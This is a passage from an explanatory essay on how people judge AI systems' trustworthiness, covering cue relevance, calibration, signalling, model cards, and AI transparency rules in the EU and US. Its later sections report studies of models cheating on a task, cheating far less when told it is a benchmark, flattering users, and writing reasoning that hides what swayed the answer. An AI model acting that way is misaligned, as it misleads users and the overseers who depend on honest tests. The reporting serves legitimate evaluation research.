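| Best cue withheld, the rest perfectly weighed | 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The two doctors are equally inaccurate but need different remedies. If the first doctor learned to weigh the cues perfectly, her r would double to 0.72. If she instead had complete information (Re = 1) but weighed it as badly as before, her r would rise only to 0.45. The second doctor already weighs the cues perfectly, and perfect consistency would raise her r only to 0.40. If the developers released the missing cue and this raised Re to 0.8, her r would also reach 0.72, provided she weighed the new cue as well as the others.

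The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected values for these terms from 78 papers about many kinds of judgement, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks. In the working paper, r averaged 0.55, G 0.81, Rs 0.80 and Re 0.79, so poor weighing, inconsistency and uninformative cues reduced accuracy by similar amounts. These averages don't support Brunswik's view that the cues are the more basic source of error, but they don't refute it either, because experimenters designed many of the tasks and could decide how informative the cues would be.

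The data support treating the quality of information and the quality of its use as separate problems. Re, which measures how much the cues reveal, had almost no correlation with the measures of how people use them, G (−0.01) and Rs (0.08). People therefore handled cues about equally well whether the cues revealed a lot or a little. However, G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, so a developer who publishes a dozen extra figures might raise Re but lower G. This comparison is between different tasks, and those with more cues may have been harder in other ways.

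A simple remedy for inconsistency may be to replace the judge with a formula that uses the judge's own weights. Rs would then be 1 and accuracy would be G·Re, which averages 0.64 in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. A hospital might likewise judge programs more accurately if it scored them all with the same written formula, even if the weights came from its own imperfect doctors.

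C matters when people know something that the researchers left out. If the second doctor had also heard useful things about the programs from engineers, and this raised C to 0.5, the second half of the equation would add about 0.20 and her r would rise from 0.36 to 0.56. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.03 when experimenters gave people the cues, but 0.13 when people had to find or work out the cues themselves. Most users of AI have to do the latter, so a study that records only the cues on the screen could underestimate what they know.

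The equation was not designed for AI, and Schlicker and colleagues do not use it. They borrow the lens model's structure but expect people to combine cues in nonlinear ways, so that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, can change the whole impression. For example, a doctor might reject any program that has ever leaked patients' photographs, however accurate it is. Even if she always applied this rule, a linear formula would predict her ratings badly, and researchers who saw the low Rs might wrongly call her inconsistent. The numbers in the earlier example therefore illustrate how different failures can produce the same result, and are not estimates for real users.

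### Calibration and discrimination

A correlation also leaves out something that matters to anyone with a fixed standard. It shows whether a person's estimates rise and fall with the truth, but not whether they are at the right level. Suppose that two doctors, Anna and Ben, estimate the accuracy of three programs:

| Program | Actual accuracy | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
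| A | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| B | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| C | 75% | 95% | 65% |

Anna overestimates every program's accuracy by 20 points, but she ranks the programs perfectly, and the correlation between her estimates and their actual accuracy is 1. She has perfect discrimination, the ability to tell good systems from bad ones, but she lacks calibration, because her estimates don't match the actual levels. Ben is calibrated, since the programs he puts at 65% are right 65% of the time on average, but he cannot tell them apart.

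Whether Anna or Ben does better depends on the decision. If the clinic has to buy one of the three, Anna will choose the best and Ben can only guess. If the clinic needs at least 80% accuracy, Ben will correctly reject all three, while Anna will accept B and C. Anna's error is easier to correct, because she only has to subtract 20 points. Ben needs information that distinguishes the programs, or a better understanding of the information he has.

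Lee and See drew a similar distinction between calibration and resolution, which is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. Resolution differs slightly from discrimination. A doctor who put the three programs at 64%, 65% and 66% would also rank them perfectly, but her resolution would be low, because a 20-point difference in accuracy would move her estimate by only two points. Lee and See added specificity, which is how closely trust follows particular functions or circumstances. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, they expected all three properties to reduce misuse and disuse.

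People can also judge one quality of a system accurately and misjudge another. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compares how students and staff see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT. It extends the question of whether perception matches reality to individual features such as privacy and hallucinations. It draws on Schlicker and colleagues' reasoning about cues but does not test experimentally whether the cues have the proposed effects.

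"Calibrated trust" has caused confusion because researchers use it for at least three things. Schlicker and colleagues find that some use it for a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, and others for a match between trust and a property of the system, usually accuracy. A third group uses it to mean that people accept the system's correct outputs and reject its incorrect ones. This third meaning concerns reliance, and it also requires people to judge whether each output is correct. A doctor may know that a program is right 95% of the time without knowing whether the answer in front of her is one of the wrong 5%.

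### Accurate and justified perceptions

Schlicker and colleagues also object that the phrase encourages people to confuse an accurate perception with a justified one. A perception is accurate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, and justified if the trustor made appropriate use of the available cues she detected. A trustor can therefore use those cues well and still misjudge the system.

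A melanoma program may be 90% accurate overall but only 80% accurate on dark skin. If the developer publishes only the overall figure, a patient with dark skin who reads the test report carefully may conclude that the program probably meets her standard of 90%. Her perception is justified but inaccurate. Schlicker and colleagues warn against accusing people in her position of lacking calibrated trust. Making the missing information available would be better.

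In the equation, G·Rs is the part of accuracy that depends on the judge. It is 0.9 for the doctor whose best cue the developers withheld and 0.45 for the doctor who weighed good cues badly, although both have an r of 0.36. But G·Rs is only a rough measure of justification, because it compares a person's weights with the best possible ones, which she may have had no way of knowing. A patient who gives too much weight to a certificate might be reasonable if she has only ever read that such certificates are reliable.

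The definition also seems too generous. If only detected cues count, a doctor can have a justified view of a program without ever opening the manual, even if the first page lists the program's limitations. She has made good use of the little she noticed, but most people would say that she should have looked. A stricter definition would include the cues that a reasonable person in her position would have found. Nguyen argues that people with limited time and attention must often stop asking questions. How much searching is reasonable depends on the stakes, and a doctor choosing a program to detect cancer has more reason to read the manual than someone installing a phone app.

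A perception can also be accurate without being justified. Suppose another doctor believes a program is 90% accurate because she likes the company's logo, and the program happens to be 90% accurate. Comparing her belief with the program's actual accuracy would reveal no error. But if the next version has the same logo and is only 70% accurate, she will still believe it is 90% accurate.

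## Relevance: which information reveals how good a system is

A cue is relevant if it is more common among good systems than among bad ones, or the reverse. Suppose that half the melanoma programs on the market meet a clinic's standard, and that 80% of those good programs come with some feature, such as a polished demonstration video. How much the clinic can learn from the feature depends on how many bad programs have it too:

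| Good programs with the feature | Bad programs with the feature | Chance that a program with the feature is good | Correlation between feature and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | 0 |

In the last row, the clinic learns nothing, because it already knew that half the programs were good. The good programs are the same in every row, so the feature stopped being informative only because the developers of bad programs copied it.

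Relevance also depends on the standard used to judge the system. A test of accuracy does not show whether photographs stay inside the hospital. A cue about a whole system, such as its error rate, does not reveal which individual answers are wrong.

### Common cues compared

A system's error rate on similar cases is usually the most relevant cue to its accuracy, because it is measured on a sample of the behaviour the trustor cares about. The main difficulty is deciding which cases count as similar. For example, a program tested on sharp hospital photographs may do much worse on pictures that patients take with their phones.

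A system's stated confidence is a cue to whether a particular answer is right. It is relevant if the answers the system marks as more certain are right more often, even if the confidence numbers are too high. This property, called discrimination, matters more here than calibration. A program that displays 95% confidence for every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors.

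An explanation can be relevant because of what it contains. If a program highlights the ruler next to a mole instead of the mole, the doctor has found a serious flaw. The fact that a program gives explanations is much weaker evidence of how good it is, since a developer can add them to almost any program.

Fluent writing was once a reasonable sign of competence, because people usually need some knowledge and effort to write clearly about a technical subject. Language models can write fluently without being competent, so neither fluency nor a human-like manner is good evidence of how competent a system is.

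A brand is an indirect cue. A company with a good record may test its products more carefully, but buyers cannot tell from its name which model a product uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable. A buyer would be right to infer from the two names that the safeguards differ, but wrong to infer that one product is better at mathematics.

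People also take an AI's agreement with their own opinion as a sign of its ability. Liao and Sundar suggest in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that this may be acceptable for experts but not for novices, and some arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the person is right with probability u and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has the probability:

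a·u + (1 − a)·(1 − u)

A doctor who is right 90% of the time will agree with a program that is 90% accurate in 82% of cases, and with one that is 60% accurate in only 58%. Agreement is a relevant cue for her because it helps her tell the two programs apart. It is irrelevant for a novice who is guessing and is right half the time, because he will agree with any program in 50% of cases, however accurate it is.

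### Warranted cues and prominent irrelevant ones

Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions: the developer uses it truthfully; it reflects the model's ability, the intentions behind the model or the soundness of its process; and it leads the intended users to an accurate judgement. Even a true and relevant error rate would fail the last condition if patients misread it, so the same cue can be warranted for doctors but not for their patients.

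Evidence of a model's quality can come from the model or its development, such as its outputs and test results. Audits and other users' reviews come from outside but can also be relevant evidence.

Their main worry about relevance is that prominent cues, such as the look of the interface, shape people's trust without reflecting the model's quality. Research on websites suggests that appearance matters a great deal. Liao and Sundar describe a survey of 2,500 people in which B. J. Fogg identified 18 kinds of cue that people notice when they judge a site. People mentioned design most often.

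Developers can't simply remove such cues, because every AI system has some appearance and a clear layout helps people use it. Liao and Sundar suggest making the cues less prominent while users are still forming an opinion, pointing users to better cues, or reminding them that the design came from a template. Such a reminder would be unusual in a commercial product, because the developer profits from the impression the reminder is meant to correct.

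Interface design is also sometimes relevant. A developer who designs the interface carefully may also test the program carefully, and in a market where this was generally true, a program's appearance would correlate with its accuracy. Whether it does depends on the market and can change over time.

### When figures go out of date

A correctly measured accuracy rate can mislead when the system is used on a different group of people. The melanoma program that does worse on dark skin was 90% accurate overall on test photographs, two thirds of which showed light skin. In a district where only one third of the patients have light skin, the same software is 85% accurate, five points below the published figure.

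Developers also change the software and keep the name. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026), describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 worked on a task that offered an obvious chance to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, though peralice calls the experiment very tentative. Anyone who relied on the older figure would have overestimated how often the new version cheats on that task.

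Even the same version of a model can behave very differently in two products. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built four assistants on a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, and varied only the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. In one test, the assistant answered a question and was then pressed repeatedly to accept a different answer. Its accuracy under this pressure was 81.9% when its instructions put accuracy first and 8.7% when they put agreement first. An accuracy figure for "GPT-5.4-mini" is therefore a poor guide to an app built on it unless the app's instructions are similar to those used in the test.

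One remedy would be to give performance figures an expiry date, as manufacturers do with medicines. A figure could simply lapse when the developer alters the model or its instructions. Changes in patients or cameras are harder to handle because the developer may not hear of them, so a calendar date would be a guess at how long conditions will last. If the date is too late, people rely on an outdated figure, and if it is too early, they discard a valid one and small developers have to pay for unnecessary tests.

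A clinic could also test the program regularly on its own recent cases, but it would need a lot of them. If the program is 90% accurate, an estimate from 100 cases has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the clinic could easily miss a fall to 85%.

### Signalling: what a bad developer can't afford

Developers have a motive to copy any feature that impresses buyers. Signalling theory, which biologists and economists use to study communication between parties who may gain by deceiving each other, explains why some cues survive this. Let g be what a developer gains when buyers believe its system is good. Producing the cue costs the developer of a good system c₁ and the developer of a bad one c₂. The cue separates good systems from bad if:

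c₁ < g < c₂

Information reveals how good a system is when it is worth producing for the developer of a good system but not for the developer of a bad one. Suppose a hospital contract covers 10,000 diagnoses and is worth £500,000 to the winner. An elegant interface costs £50,000 whether the program behind it is good or bad, so both developers will pay for one, and the hospital can't use it to tell which program is better.

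Now suppose a developer can promise to pay the hospital £1,000 for every wrong diagnosis. A program with a 2% error rate would make 200 errors, and the promise would cost its developer £200,000. A program with a 10% error rate would make 1,000 errors and cost its developer £1 million, twice what the contract is worth. Only the good program's developer can afford to make the promise, so a hospital that receives it has reason to believe the program is good. That inference holds only if the hospital discovers the errors, developers know their own error rates, and the developer will still exist when the hospital claims the money.

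Liao and Sundar draw on signalling theory to recommend that the industry prefer "expensive" cues, meaning those that require an investment of any kind from the developer to present believably. Their examples are thorough documentation, approval by review boards and features that let users customize the system. They admit that this preference could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

The definition leaves out the most important part of the theory, the difference between c₁ and c₂. A rich company with a bad program can pay for customization features as easily as a rich company with a good one. Liao and Sundar note that showing an accuracy figure costs a developer less than building a user-friendly display of explanations. By their rule the display would be the better cue, but it is probably less useful to a buyer who wants to know about accuracy.

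A cue that is easy for an honest developer to provide can also be informative, provided that other people can check it. A developer that lets outsiders repeat its tests has little to fear unless it has lied about the results, which they might expose. Lying is not worthwhile if the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. For example, if a developer could gain £500,000 by lying and had a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed £5 million to deter it. Cues that people could check but rarely do are therefore less informative than they seem. Outsiders also need test cases that the developer has not seen, because it can tune the program to do well on cases it knows.

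### Training for approval

Signalling theory assumes that developers choose what impression to make, but a language model can acquire misleading cues without anyone choosing them. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, which makes the preferred kinds of answer more common. This improves the model when people can recognize the better answer, but when they can't, they go by signs such as a confident tone, and training strengthens those signs whether or not the answers improve.

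Agreement is one of those signs. Naveed and Fain cite research by Sharma and colleagues showing that preference data can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with users, flattering them or avoiding criticism when an independent judgement would be more useful.

Sycophancy removes most of the relevance that agreement had for the expert doctor. Suppose a program repeats her opinion in nine cases out of ten and works out its own answer in the tenth. She would then agree with the 90% accurate version in about 98% of cases and with the 60% accurate version in about 96%. The gap between them would be about two points, compared with 24 when the programs answered independently.

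Flattery may make a model's responses less relevant to judging how good it is, and may also increase people's trust in it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and moral character more.

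Besides assistants that put accuracy or agreement first, Naveed and Fain tested a mildly sycophantic one and a baseline with no special instructions, which showed the model's ordinary behaviour. The baseline was already quite agreeable. On one benchmark it sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first assistant and 89.5% for the most sycophantic one. The baseline's accuracy under pressure was 59.6%.

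They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four assistants. Another 198 people used an assistant for feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Their ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic assistants did not differ significantly.

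Participants therefore trusted the assistant that did best under pressure less than one that did much worse. But they could not see those test results. They were discussing matters of opinion or improving an email, and neither task shows whether an assistant will abandon a correct fact when someone objects. Their ratings may have been reasonable responses to what they saw. The difference may not have mattered for the emails, because the final drafts were about equally good with all four assistants. The danger is that someone who found an assistant pleasant while writing an email will later ask it about a drug dose.

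More flattery does not always bring more trust, however. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compares responses at five levels: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and "hyper-sycophantic". Participants noticed the differences, especially between affirmative and sycophantic responses. They rated neutral or affirmative responses higher than critical ones, but their ratings fell as the flattery became excessive. The fall seemed somewhat smaller for some conflicts in personal relationships, where people may tolerate more validation.

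These results are consistent if people like support but recognize grovelling. Training on approval would then tend to produce a model that agrees with users slightly more often than the facts justify, rather than one that agrees with everything. That may be worse for users' judgement, because they can discount flattery they notice, but a model that seems balanced gives them no reason to.

### Models that recognize a test

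Test results lose relevance if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for internal signs of such recognition in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's system card, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts these signs were connected with a choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the card has little or nothing on whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

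In the experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This is one artificial task, but if the pattern holds generally, a test that the newer model recognizes as a test will make it look more honest than it is in ordinary use.

### Whether written reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer

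Many models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. A chain of thought is a relevant cue to the model's process only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually arrived at the answer. Whether or not it is faithful, it looks like an ideal cue because it appears to show users the process as well as the result.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides the faithfulness of written reasoning into three requirements. The reasoning must determine the answer, it must contain all the information from the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must actually use the reasoning. A model fails the last requirement if it gets its answer directly from the prompt and writes a justification to go with it, even if the justification is sensible.

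Researchers test for this by asking a question, then asking it again with a misleading hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint must have influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* gives an example in which the answer changes to match the hint, while the reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that when reasoning models relied on a hint, this appeared in their chains of thought less than 20% of the time.

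A user therefore learns little from a chain of thought that does not mention an improper influence. Suppose a hint swayed the model in 50 cases out of 100, and the chain of thought mentions this influence in 20% of those 50. That leaves 90 cases without a mention: 40 in which the hint swayed the model and 50 in which it did not. The hint therefore swayed the model in 44% of the cases without a mention. Reading such a chain of thought lowers the user's estimate only from 50% to 44%, whereas a mention would be strong evidence that the hint swayed the model.

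Tests that give a model hints may show chains of thought at their least faithful, because the model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2025 which found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that reasoning is often "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer. A long calculation that the model could not do in one step is therefore better evidence of its reasoning than a page of argument for an answer it already had.

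Other experiments alter the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes work on Claude models in which researchers cut the chain of thought short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a serious mistake into its reasoning, the answer probably did not depend on that step. These experiments suggest that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a user cannot assume that a model whose reasoning is faithful on one kind of question will reason faithfully on another.

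Training might make a model's written reasons match its behaviour more closely. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be self-consistent, and proposes rewarding a model when its behaviour matches the reasons it wrote down. If a model writes that it refused a loan because of the applicant's low income, researchers can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. This reward depends on the model's behaviour rather than on whether people find its reasoning convincing, so it avoids the main fault of training for approval. But it covers only the factors that someone thinks to vary.

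### Proofs that a machine can check

For some kinds of reasoning, it doesn't matter whether the text is faithful. A valid mathematical proof establishes its conclusion even if the author found it by guessing. Programmers can use such proofs for software. They specify in a formal language what a program should do, and a person or an AI constructs a proof that the program does it. A separate, usually much smaller program called a proof checker then verifies every step.

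A proof of this kind is a cue that is hard to fake. Fluent writing and flattery don't affect a proof checker, and no amount of money will buy a valid proof of a false claim about the program, unless the checker has a bug or the proof starts from a false assumption. AI is making proofs cheaper. Anthropic reports that its 5.2 models put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Cheaper proofs would be worse cues by Liao and Sundar's measure of expense, but they are better cues by the inequality c₁ < g < c₂, because the cost falls for developers whose claims are true and stays prohibitive for the rest.

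A proof does not show whether the formal claim is the one people care about. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The programmer should also have required that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

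A programmer can repair that specification in one line. Nobody can write a similar specification for a melanoma program, because there is no formal definition of what a melanoma looks like in a photograph. Researchers can sometimes prove narrower claims about such a program, for instance that a slight change in brightness will never alter its answer on a given picture. That answer could still be wrong at every brightness. A proof about the software also assumes that the hardware works and the camera took a usable picture. A clinic still has to test the program on patients to find out how many cancers it misses.

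## Availability: what information people can get

A test of a melanoma program on patients like a clinic's own is an excellent cue to the program's accuracy, but only if somebody runs it and the clinic learns the result before deciding. Information about an AI system can be missing because nobody has produced it, the developer withholds it, it exists somewhere other than where people make the decision, or it comes too late. A law that makes developers publish what they know addresses withholding but does much less about the other problems.

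### How information goes missing

In August 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial disparities in the commercial decision tools they used. The California Department of Justice (2026) summarized the answers in a letter to the federal government. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking how this affected bias. If nobody measured the effect, doctors could not have learned whether the change had worked, even under a disclosure rule. Doctors lack similar information when they never learn which of their patients turned out to have cancer.

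Many of the hospitals also said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased, and that important information was often behind "proprietary walls". This information may well have existed, and a law or purchase contract could have required vendors to disclose it.

Governments withhold information too. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the pilot's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six AI vendors in the first three months without telling the public. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84% by approving 22 of every 38 requests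 that the AI had not.

Sometimes one part of an organization has information that another part needs. A hospital's purchasing committee may know how often a sepsis alert is wrong, while the doctor on the night shift sees only the alert. Or nurses may learn that an alert is unreliable, but the committee renews the contract without asking them.

The California letter also describes a case in which information came too late to help hospitals decide whether to adopt an algorithm. Hospitals and insurers across the United States used the algorithm to choose patients for extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because it used the cost of past care as a measure of medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally sick white patients. Hospitals could still use this finding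 to correct the algorithm.

### Model cards and system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with each model. A model card covers the model's intended uses, the data behind it, how the developer tested it and its known limitations. Its most useful feature is the breakdown of results by group. A card for the melanoma program would show its lower accuracy on dark skin, which can't be seen in the overall figure. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the cards to serve readers including other developers, buyers, policymakers and the people a model affects.

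Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents called system cards for their main models. These include descriptions of a model's safeguards and the results of tests for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour. The developer usually decides what goes into them, and some run to more than a hundred pages. System cards are valuable to safety researchers and regulators, but much less useful to someone wondering whether to ask a chatbot about a drug dose.

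The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had also changed some indicators and added companies, so the drop does not reflect only changes in the same companies' behaviour. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release. The scores measure only disclosure, so a high score does not mean that a company's models are better.

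Low scores are puzzling because, according to one economic argument, good developers should disclose without any law. Suppose three programs are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, and buyers know these figures but not which program has which. If nobody publishes their program's accuracy, buyers assume that each program is 80% accurate, so the developer of the 90% program gains by publishing. The other two programs average 75%, so the developer of the 80% program publishes too, and buyers can work out that the last one is 70% accurate. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

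The argument assumes that developers know their own figures and can publish them easily, and that buyers agree on what counts as better and treat a missing figure as a bad sign. For training data, at least one of these assumptions is false, because buyers have no common scale for ranking it. Buyers may also fail to notice an omission, particularly when most of a developer's competitors leave out the same information.

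### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act does not leave disclosure to the market. Article 13 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing and some medical devices. Providers, meaning the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must supply instructions to deployers, the organizations that use it. The instructions have to cover:

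- the provider's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that could affect them
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people
- where appropriate, information about the input, training and test data
- how to interpret its output, and what human oversight it needs
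- the hardware it requires, its expected lifetime and its maintenance
- changes that the provider has planned in advance
- where relevant, how deployers can collect and read its logs

The item about particular groups is the one that would reveal the melanoma program's problem with dark skin, but the words "when appropriate" give the provider some discretion to leave it out. Article 13 also gives the information to the clinic and not to the patient, who depends on the clinic to read it and tell her what applies to her.

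Article 13 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices.

### The American label for medical software

The United States required a similar label for some medical software but is about to drop it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department (HHS), runs a voluntary certification programme for electronic health records. In December 2023, HHS announced a new rule for the programme, HTI-1, intended to help doctors and nurses judge whether the algorithms they used were fair, valid, effective and safe (HHS, 2023). At the time, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors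 used certified software.

The rule applied to predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts, that came with certified software. Developers had to provide facts about each tool, called "source attributes". ONC had proposed 14 but settled on 31 in nine categories, according to Mondaq's *ONC steps into AI regulation*. The attributes included who had developed and paid for the tool, its intended uses, its training data, its measured performance and the schedule for rechecking it. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. They had to describe the attributes in plain language but could put the description directly on the screen, in a menu or behind a link, as HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains.

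In December 2025 ONC proposed a further rule, HTI-5, which would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and abolish the label. The California letter quotes the proposal's reasons and answers each of them:

| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Most clinical users lack the time or technical background for the label | Hospitals want this information, and ONC could improve a label that is hard to use |
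| The expected savings and benefits have not appeared | ONC offers no evidence beyond the absence of supporting research |
| Other companies that sell health AI do not have to provide one | Certified software is so common that its standards influence the whole industry |
| Removing the requirement will encourage innovation | Buyers adopt products more readily when they can trust them |

California's evidence that hospitals want information is stronger than its evidence that the label provided it. The state's inquiry began more than two years before the deadline for the labels. The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 respondents called transparency important, but people can sincerely call a document important without ever opening it.

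ONC made the rule final in October 2026. It dropped 20 of the 34 removals it had planned but kept the plan to abolish the label, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed this. The text of the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), says its general aims are to reduce the burden on developers and support innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for abolishing the label were that clinicians rarely opened it during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic objects that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review. Once the change takes effect on 28 December 2026, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to demand them in its contract, which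 is easier for a large hospital group than for a small clinic.

### What it would prove if nobody read the label

ONC claimed there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute". This does not show that nobody had. Developers may have had unpublished records of use, and the deadline for providing the labels had passed less than a year before the proposal.

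Even if good evidence showed that people rarely use the facts, there could be several reasons. The facts might be worthless, they might be useful but behind a link that a busy doctor has no reason to click, or they might be too vague or unreliable to act on. The California letter mentions that Texas reached a settlement in 2024 with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products, so buyers have some reason to doubt what developers write.

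A label can also be valuable even if only a few people read it once. Nonalgorithmic argues that the real readers of labels are the teams that buy and oversee software, not clinicians. Suppose that six committee members read a sepsis tool's label before their hospital buys the tool, and 500 doctors then use it on 20,000 patients without looking at the label. Only 1.2% of the possible readers have read the label, but it influenced the choice of tool for all 20,000 patients.

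An experiment could test whether the problem was the labels' content or their delivery. Researchers could give the labels to only some hospital committees, then ask all the committees to choose between tools whose accuracy the researchers already know. If committees with the labels chose no better than those without, even with time to read them, the problem would be the content. If they chose better while doctors on the wards still ignored the labels, the problem would be delivery, and ONC could have moved the information instead of abolishing it. ONC is right that no published research showed the labels improving hospitals' decisions. That is a reason to doubt their value, but it doesn't show that they had none.

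### Showing users signals from inside a model

A label describes a system before anyone uses it, but a chatbot's behaviour can change during a conversation. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a display that shows users these changes as they happen. The display uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

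The researchers measured six traits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose activations anyone can inspect: empathy, toxicity, romantic manner, sycophancy, sophistication and robotic manner. For empathy, they wrote five pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be empathetic and the other telling it to be unempathetic. The model answered 40 questions under each instruction, which gave 400 responses. After discarding responses that did not show the intended trait, they subtracted the average activations of the unempathetic responses from those of the empathetic ones. The result is a list of numbers, v, that represents the direction of empathy in the model's activations.

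During a conversation, they took the activations, a, at the end of each user message, just before the model replied, and computed a score:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

The dot product a · v measures how far the activations point in the direction of empathy, and dividing by the squared length of v expresses this as a multiple of v. A positive score indicates empathy and a negative one indicates its opposite. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare different traits.

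In the experiment, 246 participants in the United States each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, one with a helpful assistant and the other with a character willing to play any role. Nobody saw a display in the first conversation. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to no display, 85 to a fixed chart calculated only from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to a chart that changed after every message and marked the largest shift. Participants rated the six traits before and after each conversation. The main measure of error was the typical gap between a person's ratings after a conversation and the model's average internal scores, both on a scale from −1 to 1.

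In the first conversation, the typical error was between 0.6 and 0.7, and talking to the chatbot did not reduce it. In the second, people who had either chart made errors 0.36 standard deviations smaller than those without one. Errors were 0.32 standard deviations smaller with the changing chart than with the fixed one. The charts helped mainly with the role-playing character, whose behaviour varied more. People who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, although their predictions had not improved. Those who saw one did not become more confident.

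The fixed chart had the same weakness as any label that developers do not update. One participant used it to guide her ratings and judged the assistant mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as she had predicted, although the internal scores had clearly indicated honesty in 10 of the 13 exchanges.

An important limitation of these results is that the researchers judged accuracy by the same internal scores that the charts displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and could not just read off one number. But a person who roughly averaged what the changing chart showed would do well even if the scores did not reflect how the chatbot treated her. The researchers checked that the scores followed the level of each trait requested in their written instructions, and the fit was close (R² of at least 0.90 for every trait). However, the people who helped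 with this check rated the instructions, not the chatbot's replies.

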